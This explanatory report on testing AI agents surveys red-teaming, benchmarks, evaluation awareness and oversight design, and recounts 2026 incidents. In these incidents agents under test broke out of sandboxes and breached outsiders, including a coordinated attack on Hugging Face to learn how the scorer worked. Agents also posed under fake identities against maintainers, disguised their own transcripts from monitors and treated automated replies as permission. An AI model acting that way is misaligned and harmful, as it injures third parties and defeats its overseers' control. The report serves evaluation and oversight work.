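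Competitions can show what many motivated people find in a few weeks, but not how often strangers will attack a deployed agent or how often they will succeed. Participants in the 2026 contest could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to bring about, advantages that real attackers would often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But participants could plant only one text and could not follow up, so the contest could not test the kind of slow pressure that worked on Ash.

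The most realistic tests use live systems. In July 2025, experts from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had already released. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have used this combination to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. A test of the model alone would have missed the flaws in the surrounding software, and a conventional security test might have dismissed them as harmless.

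Live tests can detect almost any behaviour, but only as often as it occurs, and they are hard to repeat. They can also harm people. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI says the test consisted of 122 runs with seven models.

### What an adaptive search adds

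In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) make a rare direct comparison of adaptive and fixed attacks. They tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in sealed environments on three existing sets of tasks. The agents ran on models from three Chinese developers instead of their usual ones, so the results do not show how either product performs as most customers use it.

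The attacking program first states why an agent might fail and what evidence would refute this explanation. It then designs an attack, observes the agent's response and revises the explanation. It keeps an explanation only if repeated trials support it. For the final test, the researchers allowed no further changes to the explanations and gave the program one attempt at each unseen task. It succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average, against 32.8% for the best of five rival search programs.

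The same results are also a good argument for fixed lists of attacks. Mao and colleagues replayed the attacks that came with the three sets of tasks, and these succeeded about 37% of the time on average across the same settings, a higher rate than for any of the five rival programs. On one set, they did slightly better than the new method. A business that can only replay known attacks may therefore learn a lot, at least until developers have trained their models against those attacks.

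The researchers also used the explanations to repair the conditions that made the attacks possible, which cut the attacks' success rate on one set of tasks by 41 percentage points. They could not have worked out what to repair from a benchmark score alone.

To improve the search for attacks, Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, measured how far an agent had gone towards the attacker's goal, so that their program could learn from attacks that nearly succeeded. They tested it on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates office work. On its workplace-chat tasks, their method succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best competing automatic method.

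Zhu and Yang also warn that an agent may score low because it is weak. For example, an agent that cannot work out how to make a bank transfer will not make a fraudulent one. Deployers comparing agents should therefore also look at how often each completes its legitimate tasks.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are better than red-teaming for comparing agents. A deployer choosing between two agents needs to know which fails less often under the same conditions, and an open search for failures is a poor way to find out. In the competitions, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded in 2025 and 3.2% in 2026, but this doesn't show that agents had barely improved. The models and participants were different, and in 2026 attackers also had to hide what they had done. Even within one contest, participants could choose where to spend their effort, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence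 on the results.

Benchmarks are also easy to repeat, which matters because agents change often. An old fault can return when a developer updates the model or a deployer adds a tool. Stored attacks can serve as regression tests, which software engineers run after every change to check that earlier repairs still work. The organisers of both competitions turned successful attacks into benchmarks, with 4,700 from the first and 2,679 from the second. When they replayed the 2025 set, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within ten attempts, including some models that had not been tested in the contest.

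The main weakness of a fixed test is that it becomes outdated. Developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and attackers adopt new methods. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws. Dziemian and colleagues want to hold their competition every quarter for similar reasons. They point out that new attacks have defeated defences that had a reported attack success rate of 0%.

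A sensible programme would use red teams to find new failures and benchmarks to check that old ones have not come back. A deployer with little money should probably start with a benchmark, unless the agent can do something irreversible to strangers. In that case, even a few days of open-ended red-teaming with the agent's actual tools and permissions seems more useful than refining a benchmark score.

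### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose the mailbox agent handles 300 test emails without a serious mistake. If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n clean runs, the upper limit p on the failure rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n.

A limit of 1% still allows 10,000 failures in a million emails. The business would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the limit to one in 10,000. That may be affordable for short emails but not for long, realistic tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a simulated company network where a run with the cheaper of two successful models typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 30,000 runs about $5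 million.

Serious failures can be so rare that a test of ordinary size misses them. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, reports that in a simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct across 54,218 tasks, or roughly one per 1,600. In one case, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages. A test of 300 of those tasks, chosen at random, would have had about an 83% chance of producing no flags for serious misconduct.

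The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble deployment. If all 300 emails come from polite customers, the result doesn't show how the agent would respond to hostile strangers. The runs should also be independent. Sixty emails tested five times each are weaker evidence than 300 different ones, because an agent that handles an email well once will probably do so again.

Attackers break both assumptions, since they choose the cases that suit them and try again when they fail. In the 2026 competition, attackers had the least success against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made about 140 would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. For a mailbox that anyone can write to, limiting repeated attempts may therefore matter as much as using a slightly better model.

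### Models that recognise a test

Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the agent behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Small details may reveal the test, such as a company with an odd name, an inbox with only six messages or a password left in an obvious place.

Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading its chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that the share of runs in which a model reasoned about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. One training run does not establish a trend for all models, but it does show that awareness can increase a lot during training, so an older test result may not carry over to a later version.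 The figure could also be too low, because a model may pick up signs of a test without writing about them.

An agent with tools can also investigate its surroundings. In April 2026 AISI reported on an OpenClaw agent it had placed in a sealed test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified both AISI and one of its human operators by name and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

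OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, six days after publication to acknowledge that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also added that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

A model that notices it is being tested may act more carefully because it expects to be graded, or less carefully because it assumes that nobody can get hurt. If testers know only that the model noticed the test, they cannot tell whether the measured failure rate is too low or too high.

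More realistic details help, and AISI has tried starting from real records. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how AISI researchers studied an incident involving that Anthropic model. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary so that it fits into the model's input. The researchers recreated such summaries from points just before key events, changed a piece of information and let the model continue with simulated tools to see whether the change affected what it did. The model still acted in a simulation, but it started with the history of a task it had really worked on.

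### AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which combined a targeted search with repeated measurement to test whether models would repeat a kind of misconduct seen in earlier incidents. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker hides malicious code in software the target uses, so that the target installs it. The software's maintainers and other users are third parties.

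The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios in which the agent had to solve a difficult security exercise on a specified network. The agent usually began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. It appeared to have internet access, but other language models, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated everything it encountered. Each scenario ran five times, for up to 200 turns. The simulating model could rewind a run and try again if the agent noticed a mistake in the simulation.

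GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Along the way, it sometimes created false identities or used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios, so its result of zero is less certain.

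The headline about "being told not to" fits only part of the test. In the main runs, the instructions listed the networks in scope but did not expressly forbid anything else. The researchers then took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. With so few runs, the true rate with the added sentence could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

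In 82% of runs across those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. An attentive person might have refused, so the result is most relevant to agents that run unattended. A deployer who relies on such an automatic reply should probably change it.

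The 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use, because the researchers told the scenario-writing model which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour. They also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs meant to block such activity. However, some runs ended because the agent was still struggling with a simulated sign-up check, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

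Souly and colleagues regard simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness, as the main potential limitation. Astra sometimes pointed out errors in the simulation, but in other cases it described an outside maintainer as a real person. The researchers believe simulation awareness may have caused some of the misconduct. It is harder to attribute misconduct to this awareness in the runs where Astra treated the maintainer as real, although a model's statements about its surroundings are imperfect evidence of what guides its actions.

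The same two models ranked in the opposite order on other tests. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. In the simulation where Astra received 34 serious flags, Sol received 73. Both sets of results could be right if Astra is safer across a wide range of everyday tasks but more dangerous when it is stuck on a difficult security exercise with an apparent route to the internet. Deployers should give more weight to the broad tests if they want an agent for office work, but should worry about AISI's results if they want one for security work.

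### What a test report has to state

AISI's later test of the simulated company network shows how much the conditions matter. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while Sol never did. AISI disclosed that it had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, and that no security staff were there to respond. A configuration error had also given the models more access at the start than the researchers intended. Mathur and Help Net Security both reported the error. Had they left it out, a business might have taken the result as proof that these models could break into a similar network from outside.

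Before anyone relies on a test of an agent, the report should state:

- which version of the model and software the testers used, with which tools, permissions and safeguards, and on what date;
- which parts of the environment were real, who played the other people, and how long each run lasted;
- who or what carried out the attacks, what they knew about the agent, and how many attempts they could make;
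- how the testers chose the scenarios, how many different ones they used, how often they ran each, and which runs they left out;
- the number of failures as well as the percentage, with a range of uncertainty, and how often the agent completed its legitimate work;
- how the testers scored the runs, and whether people checked the scoring and looked for cheating;
- what signs there were that the model had recognised the test, and whether this seemed to make it more careful or less;
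- any faults in the setup, and which later changes to the agent would require a new test.

AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that gets the right answer by exploiting a weakness in the test has not shown the skill that its score implies.

Testers have good reason to withhold details that could help attackers. Dziemian and colleagues published the test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an openly available model, but not on any closed model. They gave the full collection to government institutes rather than publishing it. Testers can still report the number of attempts and the attackers' access, which help a deployer judge the test without revealing how to repeat the attacks.

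## When tests and training runs harm outsiders

Giving an agent working accounts and real recipients helps a realistic test find more failures, but it also allows the agent to hurt someone. A person who receives a deceptive email from an agent under test has not agreed to take part and probably does not know about the test.

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents they were testing had acted against outsiders. All three were measuring hacking skills and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access, but OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep theirs offline, which shows that testers can endanger outsiders even when they don't plan to connect agents to the internet.

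### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine part of the incident.

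Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service that supplied their machines with software packages.

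They also turned that service into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. From 11 to 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

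Accounts of the motive differ. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which led the company to believe that the agents attacked it to steal the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags. But they had concluded from ExploitGym's published paper that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

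METR had better evidence on this point because it had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, while Hugging Face worked from a log of the agents' actions. But the transcripts were so long that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI says its own version of the scorer did not include the check, so the intrusion could not have improved the agents' scores.

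Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part. One agent stopped over the same concern, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

The attack also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes how an agent took control of an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. Agents also used a stranger's account at another company to store credentials. Agents had already behaved similarly during training. On 13 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it searched Hugging Face for it with a user's access token that someone had left exposed on the internet. Later that month, agents in other research work used six exposed tokens to create a repository on the site, and one of them built a relay there to reach the wider internet.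 OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

### Who noticed, and what OpenAI changed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. It informed law enforcement and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The staff switched to an openly available model on their own machines.

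On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems. On 20 July its investigators found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced because of the attack, which linked the suspicious activity to the attack. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role the next day.

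OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings, based on the company's technical report. The clearest came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alarm and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, closed some of the gaps and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the response either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered.

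OpenAI had programs that monitor agents' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It now requires such monitoring for all tests and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, whereas the run on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of its test machines and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

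### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The runs used test environments from Irregular, a security company that builds and runs such tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

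Four of the six runs affected the same company. Irregular had invented a target whose name matched the web address of a real business. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, it attacked the real one, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its chain of thought that the system was real, but continued.

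Mythos 5 caused the second breach indirectly. It found invented setup instructions that named a nonexistent software package, so it wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To open an account there, it needed an email address, and it also tried to get money for a phone number. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, from which the model got credentials that it used to get further into the company's systems.

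Early in that run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

An internal research model caused the third breach. After failing to reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later identified the company as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

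Anthropic regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model departs from its intended goals and limits. That is reasonable for the open connection and the false statement in the instructions, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic also sees signs that newer models respond better, though it cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. AISI's experience with Mythos 5 that same month is another reason for caution.

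### AISI's test on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks that agents had to break into. AISI left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It emailed the maintainers under invented names and hid instructions where other people's coding agents might read them. The agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of its task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical paper reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models.

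SC Media (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir warned the project's maintainer about the malware. The agent denied the accusation and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. The maintainer refused the code. Meanwhile, a member of the public had opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

AISI says it has found no real-world harm. That may be right if harm means stolen data or damaged systems. But strangers had to spend time fending off an attack and a fake reviewer, and the agent publicly tried to discredit one of them for giving a correct warning.

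Nobody had been monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because the agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

### What 10 runs in 122 can show

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. For a share p observed in n runs, the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives the 95% interval as

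(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Here the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. The plausible range is probably wider, because the formula assumes that the runs were independent. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. That run may therefore have made misconduct in other runs more likely.

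The average also depends on the mix of models tested, because their rates differed widely. GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its unsanctioned actions in one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with one of Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs by the other five models.

None of these percentages estimates how often a commercial product would attack an outsider. AISI tested the models in a configuration that was not commercially available, and cyber classifiers in deployed products might have blocked much of the activity. Deployed agents may also have different instructions and software. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its products could cut this tendency more than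 a hundredfold. OpenAI measured this itself, on its own models and a different test, so dividing AISI's 8.2% by 100 would not give a failure rate for Mythos 5. But the result suggests that removing safeguards can change the rate greatly.

The task matters too. AISI asked the agents to break into something, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. Agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. An agent that answers customers' emails usually faces neither condition.

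Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and missing classifiers. He is right that the setup made them possible, and AISI accepts that its choices contributed. But the agents stayed within the intended scope in 112 runs, and AISI had not expected deception this severe. The results are most relevant to other laboratories that test or use models without their usual safeguards. *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, had cautioned that disclosures by two laboratories did not establish an industry pattern. AISI's disclosure five days later added a third organisation, but all three had looked at hacking tests, so the caution still applies to other kinds of work.

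### Conditions for testing with fewer victims

| Task | Outsider | Who discovered it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: exploit a flaw in a program | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and holders of exposed accounts | Hugging Face; OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic and Irregular: attack an invented company | A real company with a matching web address | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July |
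| Anthropic and Irregular: find a flag in a simulated company | A security company and other users of PyPI | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic and Irregular: attack an invented target | A company the agent found by scanning | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July |
| AISI: break into a simulated network | Maintainers and users of a GitHub project | AISI, 28 July | 4 August |

Security testers normally get permission before they attack someone's systems, and tests of agents should meet at least that standard. But asking for permission would not have prevented any of these cases, because the testers had not chosen the outsiders as targets. A company that agrees to be attacked cannot consent for others the agent attacks by mistake, so its consent is useful only if the agent cannot reach anyone else.

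Simulated substitutes reduce this risk. A tester can run a private registry, where the agent can upload anything, instead of using the public PyPI. Invented companies should have domain names that nobody can register. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" and ".example" for this purpose, and using one would have prevented the confusion over the company's name. In its September test of GPT-6 Astra, AISI went further and simulated everything the agent encountered.

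Testers need to check isolation from inside the test environment, with the same tools the agent will have. Anthropic acknowledges that careful validation of every route to the internet could have revealed the open connection before its tests began. OpenAI had tested and validated its sealed environment, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about, so checking before the test is not enough for highly capable agents. OpenAI now puts separate layers of network control around high-risk work, so an agent that gets through one layer still faces another.

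Live monitoring could catch harmful actions that isolation fails to prevent. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors after studying the incident, so they might do less well against an unfamiliar attack. Agents may also falsify the records that monitors check. METR found that agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained tool calls that an agent had successfully disguised, all on a small scale. Monitors should therefore also use network records that the agent cannot edit. AISI discovered its incident through network traffic, and plans monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

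Testers also need a rule, set in advance, for when a run must stop. Contact with any address outside an approved list would be a clear trigger, because nobody has to judge the agent's purpose. OpenAI's 30-minute rule leaves more to the staff on call, and half an hour may be a long time when hundreds of agents work at once. The company is developing a system that would end a test if nobody responds to the alert. Testers should not count on the agent to stop itself, since Anthropic's research model did so only after it had broken into a company.

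In several of these cases, agents could not complete their task as intended. AISI is adding checks that each task has a solution within its intended limits, and OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop safely. Checking tasks seems to take little work compared with an investigation, although a tester cannot always know whether a difficult security task has a solution. Letting the agent report that it is stuck, with no greater penalty than for failing, would help in those cases.

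The instructions should state truthfully what the agent can reach and what lies outside the task. In Anthropic's tests, a false statement that there was no internet access gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the test. In AISI's later simulation, adding one sentence about scope sharply reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outsiders but did not eliminate them.

### Notice and a named party

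Early notice matters most to people who don't know that anything has happened. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed, and had no reason to change their passwords until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic identified the breaches on Friday 24 July and sent its notices on Monday. When it published its account three days later, it had still been unable to reach the third organisation. A tester should contact those affected as soon as it has evidence of access, even if it cannot yet explain the cause, and should tell them what to check and which credentials to replace. Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own but still spent days investigating without knowing who had launched the agents.

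Notifying outsiders can conflict with a developer's wish to keep an unreleased model or an unrepaired flaw secret. But the developer can withhold those details and still say which of the outsiders' systems an agent entered.

Responsibility can also be unclear when two companies share the work. Anthropic wrote the prompt that ruled out internet access, but a machine in Irregular's environment provided that access. Either company could have caught the error, but neither did. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good way to run an investigation, but it does not assign duties for the next test. Before a run begins, the contract should name one person who confirms that the isolation works, can stop the run without the other company's agreement, and notifies those affected. OpenAI's plan for its own staff similarly includes deciding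 who may pause a test, who coordinates notifying outsiders, and who approves a restart.

In most cases, the developer seems a better choice than a contractor to answer for a test, since it knows what the model can do and can withdraw access to it. A contractor that runs the machines may be able to stop a test faster, so it should have that power too. This choice does not settle who owes compensation, which depends on the law as well as the contract.

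### Whether strict conditions make tests artificial again

These conditions may seem to make tests artificial again, which realistic testing was meant to avoid. An agent that meets only simulated people may recognise the simulation, and testers cannot observe what an agent would do on the rest of the internet if it can reach only approved addresses. Anthropic acknowledges this conflict and asks for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

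The objection is weak for most of the July cases. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their tests to run without open internet access, so working isolation would not have made the tests less realistic than planned. AISI did want a connection, but mainly for downloading tools, and it already used finer network controls in all its other tests. A private copy of the commonly used tools would have met much of that need. This would not have removed all risk, since OpenAI's agents escaped through this kind of service.

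Simulation can also reproduce some dangerous behaviour, as it did with GPT-6 Astra in AISI's September test. The researchers could repeat and vary the scenarios, which nobody could justify doing with real maintainers. But they knew what to look for because agents had already done something similar on the live internet. If every earlier test had been sealed off from the internet, they might not have thought to build this one.

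The objection is strongest for tests of how people respond. The malicious code failed to get into the GitHub project because one person recognised it and another listened to him. A simulated maintainer would have shown only what a model generates in that situation. Volunteers could fill part of this gap. Companies already send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, and maintainers could agree to receive suspicious contributions at an unannounced time within six months. The February study worked similarly, but Ash's false warning still went to the agent's whole contact list, so tests with volunteers still need to control whom an agent can write to.

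Volunteers who expect an attack will probably be more careful than most people, so a test with them would underestimate how often an agent's deception succeeds. Testers can reduce this bias by using long waiting periods and mixing ordinary messages in with the hostile ones. Accepting the bias that remains is better than practising deception on people who never agreed to it.

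## What human oversight of an agent requires

Human oversight of an agent requires information, time, authority and the means to act. If any one is missing, the other three may be of little use. In July 2026, AISI's security team had the authority and the means to stop its agents, but for three days it did not know that they were acting against outsiders.

### Four conditions

- Information: the overseer knows what the agent is doing or is about to do, and understands the task well enough to see whom it could harm.
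- Time: she can act on this information before the harm becomes permanent.
- Authority: her organisation lets her refuse or stop an action without first finding someone more senior.
- Means: she has a working control, such as a way to hold an email, cancel a password or shut the agent down.

An employee who reads the mailbox agent's replies may notice that it has promised a customer a refund the company doesn't owe. She then has the information she needs to intervene, but she did not have time to stop the reply if it went out a second after the agent wrote it, and she does not have the means to prevent the next one if only the IT department can switch the agent off.

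Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee a good decision. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board in June and still saw no need to stop the run. The conditions make it possible for a person to prevent harm, but a deployer has to find out separately how well that person does it.

Logging provides oversight only if people read the log while they can still correct the agent's actions. Overseers usually read logs after the agent has acted, which can be soon enough to fix a wrong calendar entry. But if the agent has emailed a customer's bank details to a stranger, someone reviewing the log that evening can only warn the customer and prevent a repeat.

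An approval button may give a person the authority and means to oversee an agent, but not the information she needs. If the request shows only the command to be run, and she cannot tell what the command does, her approval is little evidence that the command is safe.

### The person who approves everything unread

Suppose an employee has to approve every email the mailbox agent wants to send, and clicks "approve" each time without reading. If she receives thousands of requests a day, she lacks the time to read them, and the deployer has set up only the appearance of oversight. If she receives ten clear requests a day and has an hour for them, all four conditions hold, but she still exercises no oversight. The definition covers only her ability to stop a bad email, so it can be met even when she never uses that ability and customers are as unprotected as in the first case.

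Having a person approve an agent's emails without reading them can be worse than having no approval step. A deployer who believes that someone checks the emails may give the agent more permissions, and after a leak the records will show that a human approved the email. An employee who approves everything provides no more protection than the automatic go-ahead that GPT-6 Astra received in AISI's simulation.

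A reviewer's high approval rate doesn't prove that she isn't reading the emails, because most of the requests may be harmless. The deployer could test this by planting a few emails that a careful reader would refuse, such as a reply containing another customer's address, and counting how many she stops. The software would discard any she approved.

### Five forms of oversight

| Form | What it catches | What it costs | How its failure shows |
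|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Harm that a careful reader can recognise in a single request | Much of the time the agent was meant to save, and delays while it waits | Approvals within seconds and almost no refusals |
| Approving only high-stakes actions | Serious harm of the kinds the deployer has listed | Upkeep of the list and some interruptions | Harm from an action that nobody listed, or from several small ones together |
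| Watching and interrupting | Mistakes that develop slowly enough for a person to react | Someone's continuous attention | The watcher sees the damage but cannot prevent it |
| Setting limits beforehand | Any action outside the limits, at any speed, if software enforces them | Preparation, and useful work that the agent can no longer do | Harm within the agent's permissions, or a way around the limit |
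| AI monitors that alert people | Suspicious patterns in more activity than a person could read | Computing, false alarms and staff to answer them | No alert during an incident, or an alert that staff dismiss |

A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. In the Jarvis leak, an employee who saw only the request for a list of recent emails might reasonably have allowed it. To see the risk, she would have needed to know who was asking and what he had asked for before.

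If a person approves only high-stakes actions, someone has to decide which actions those are. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, says the system's designers or operators should decide this, not the agent. Its examples of actions that need approval include system resets and the deletion of critical records. Deployers also have to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. If the action could hurt an outsider, the safe default is for the agent to wait.

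The agencies also suggest using other agents as checks. A second agent can compare a new task with the organisation's policy before the first one starts, and several agents can vote on moderate-stakes actions. For high-stakes actions, the agencies also want a person's approval. However, agents that rely on the same information, as Doug and Mira did, may make the same mistake. A monitor that reads a hostile email may also follow the instructions hidden in it.

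### What 3,000 actions a day would take

Suppose the mailbox agent takes 3,000 actions a day, counting every message it opens, labels, moves or sends. A person who spent 20 seconds on each action would need 16.7 hours, or more than two working days, to review one day of the agent's activity. Twenty seconds is also little time to decide whether a reply reveals something private.

Now suppose a filter, which could be a set of rules or another model, sends 2% of the actions to a person. She gets 60 requests, and at two minutes each they take her two hours. If the filter flags 80% of harmful actions and she stops 70% of those it flags, then together they stop

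0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or 56%.

Reading everything would protect people better only if someone working at 20 seconds per action could stop more than 56% of the harmful ones.

If five of the day's actions are harmful, the filter flags four of them on average, along with 56 harmless ones. The reviewer stops 2.8 on average, and the other 2.2 go through. If the five outcomes are independent, all five are stopped on about one day in 18 (a probability of 0.56⁵). It is easy to get into the habit of approving requests unread, because a reviewer who did so for all 60 would still be right 93% of the time.

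A deployer that makes the filter more sensitive also has to pay for more review time, or it may stop fewer harmful actions. Suppose the filter flagged 10% of all actions, including 95% of the harmful ones. The reviewer would then have 300 requests, which would take ten hours at two minutes each. If she still had only two hours, she would have 24 seconds per request. If her success rate fell to 50% as a result, the filter and reviewer together would stop only 47.5% of harmful actions, fewer than before.

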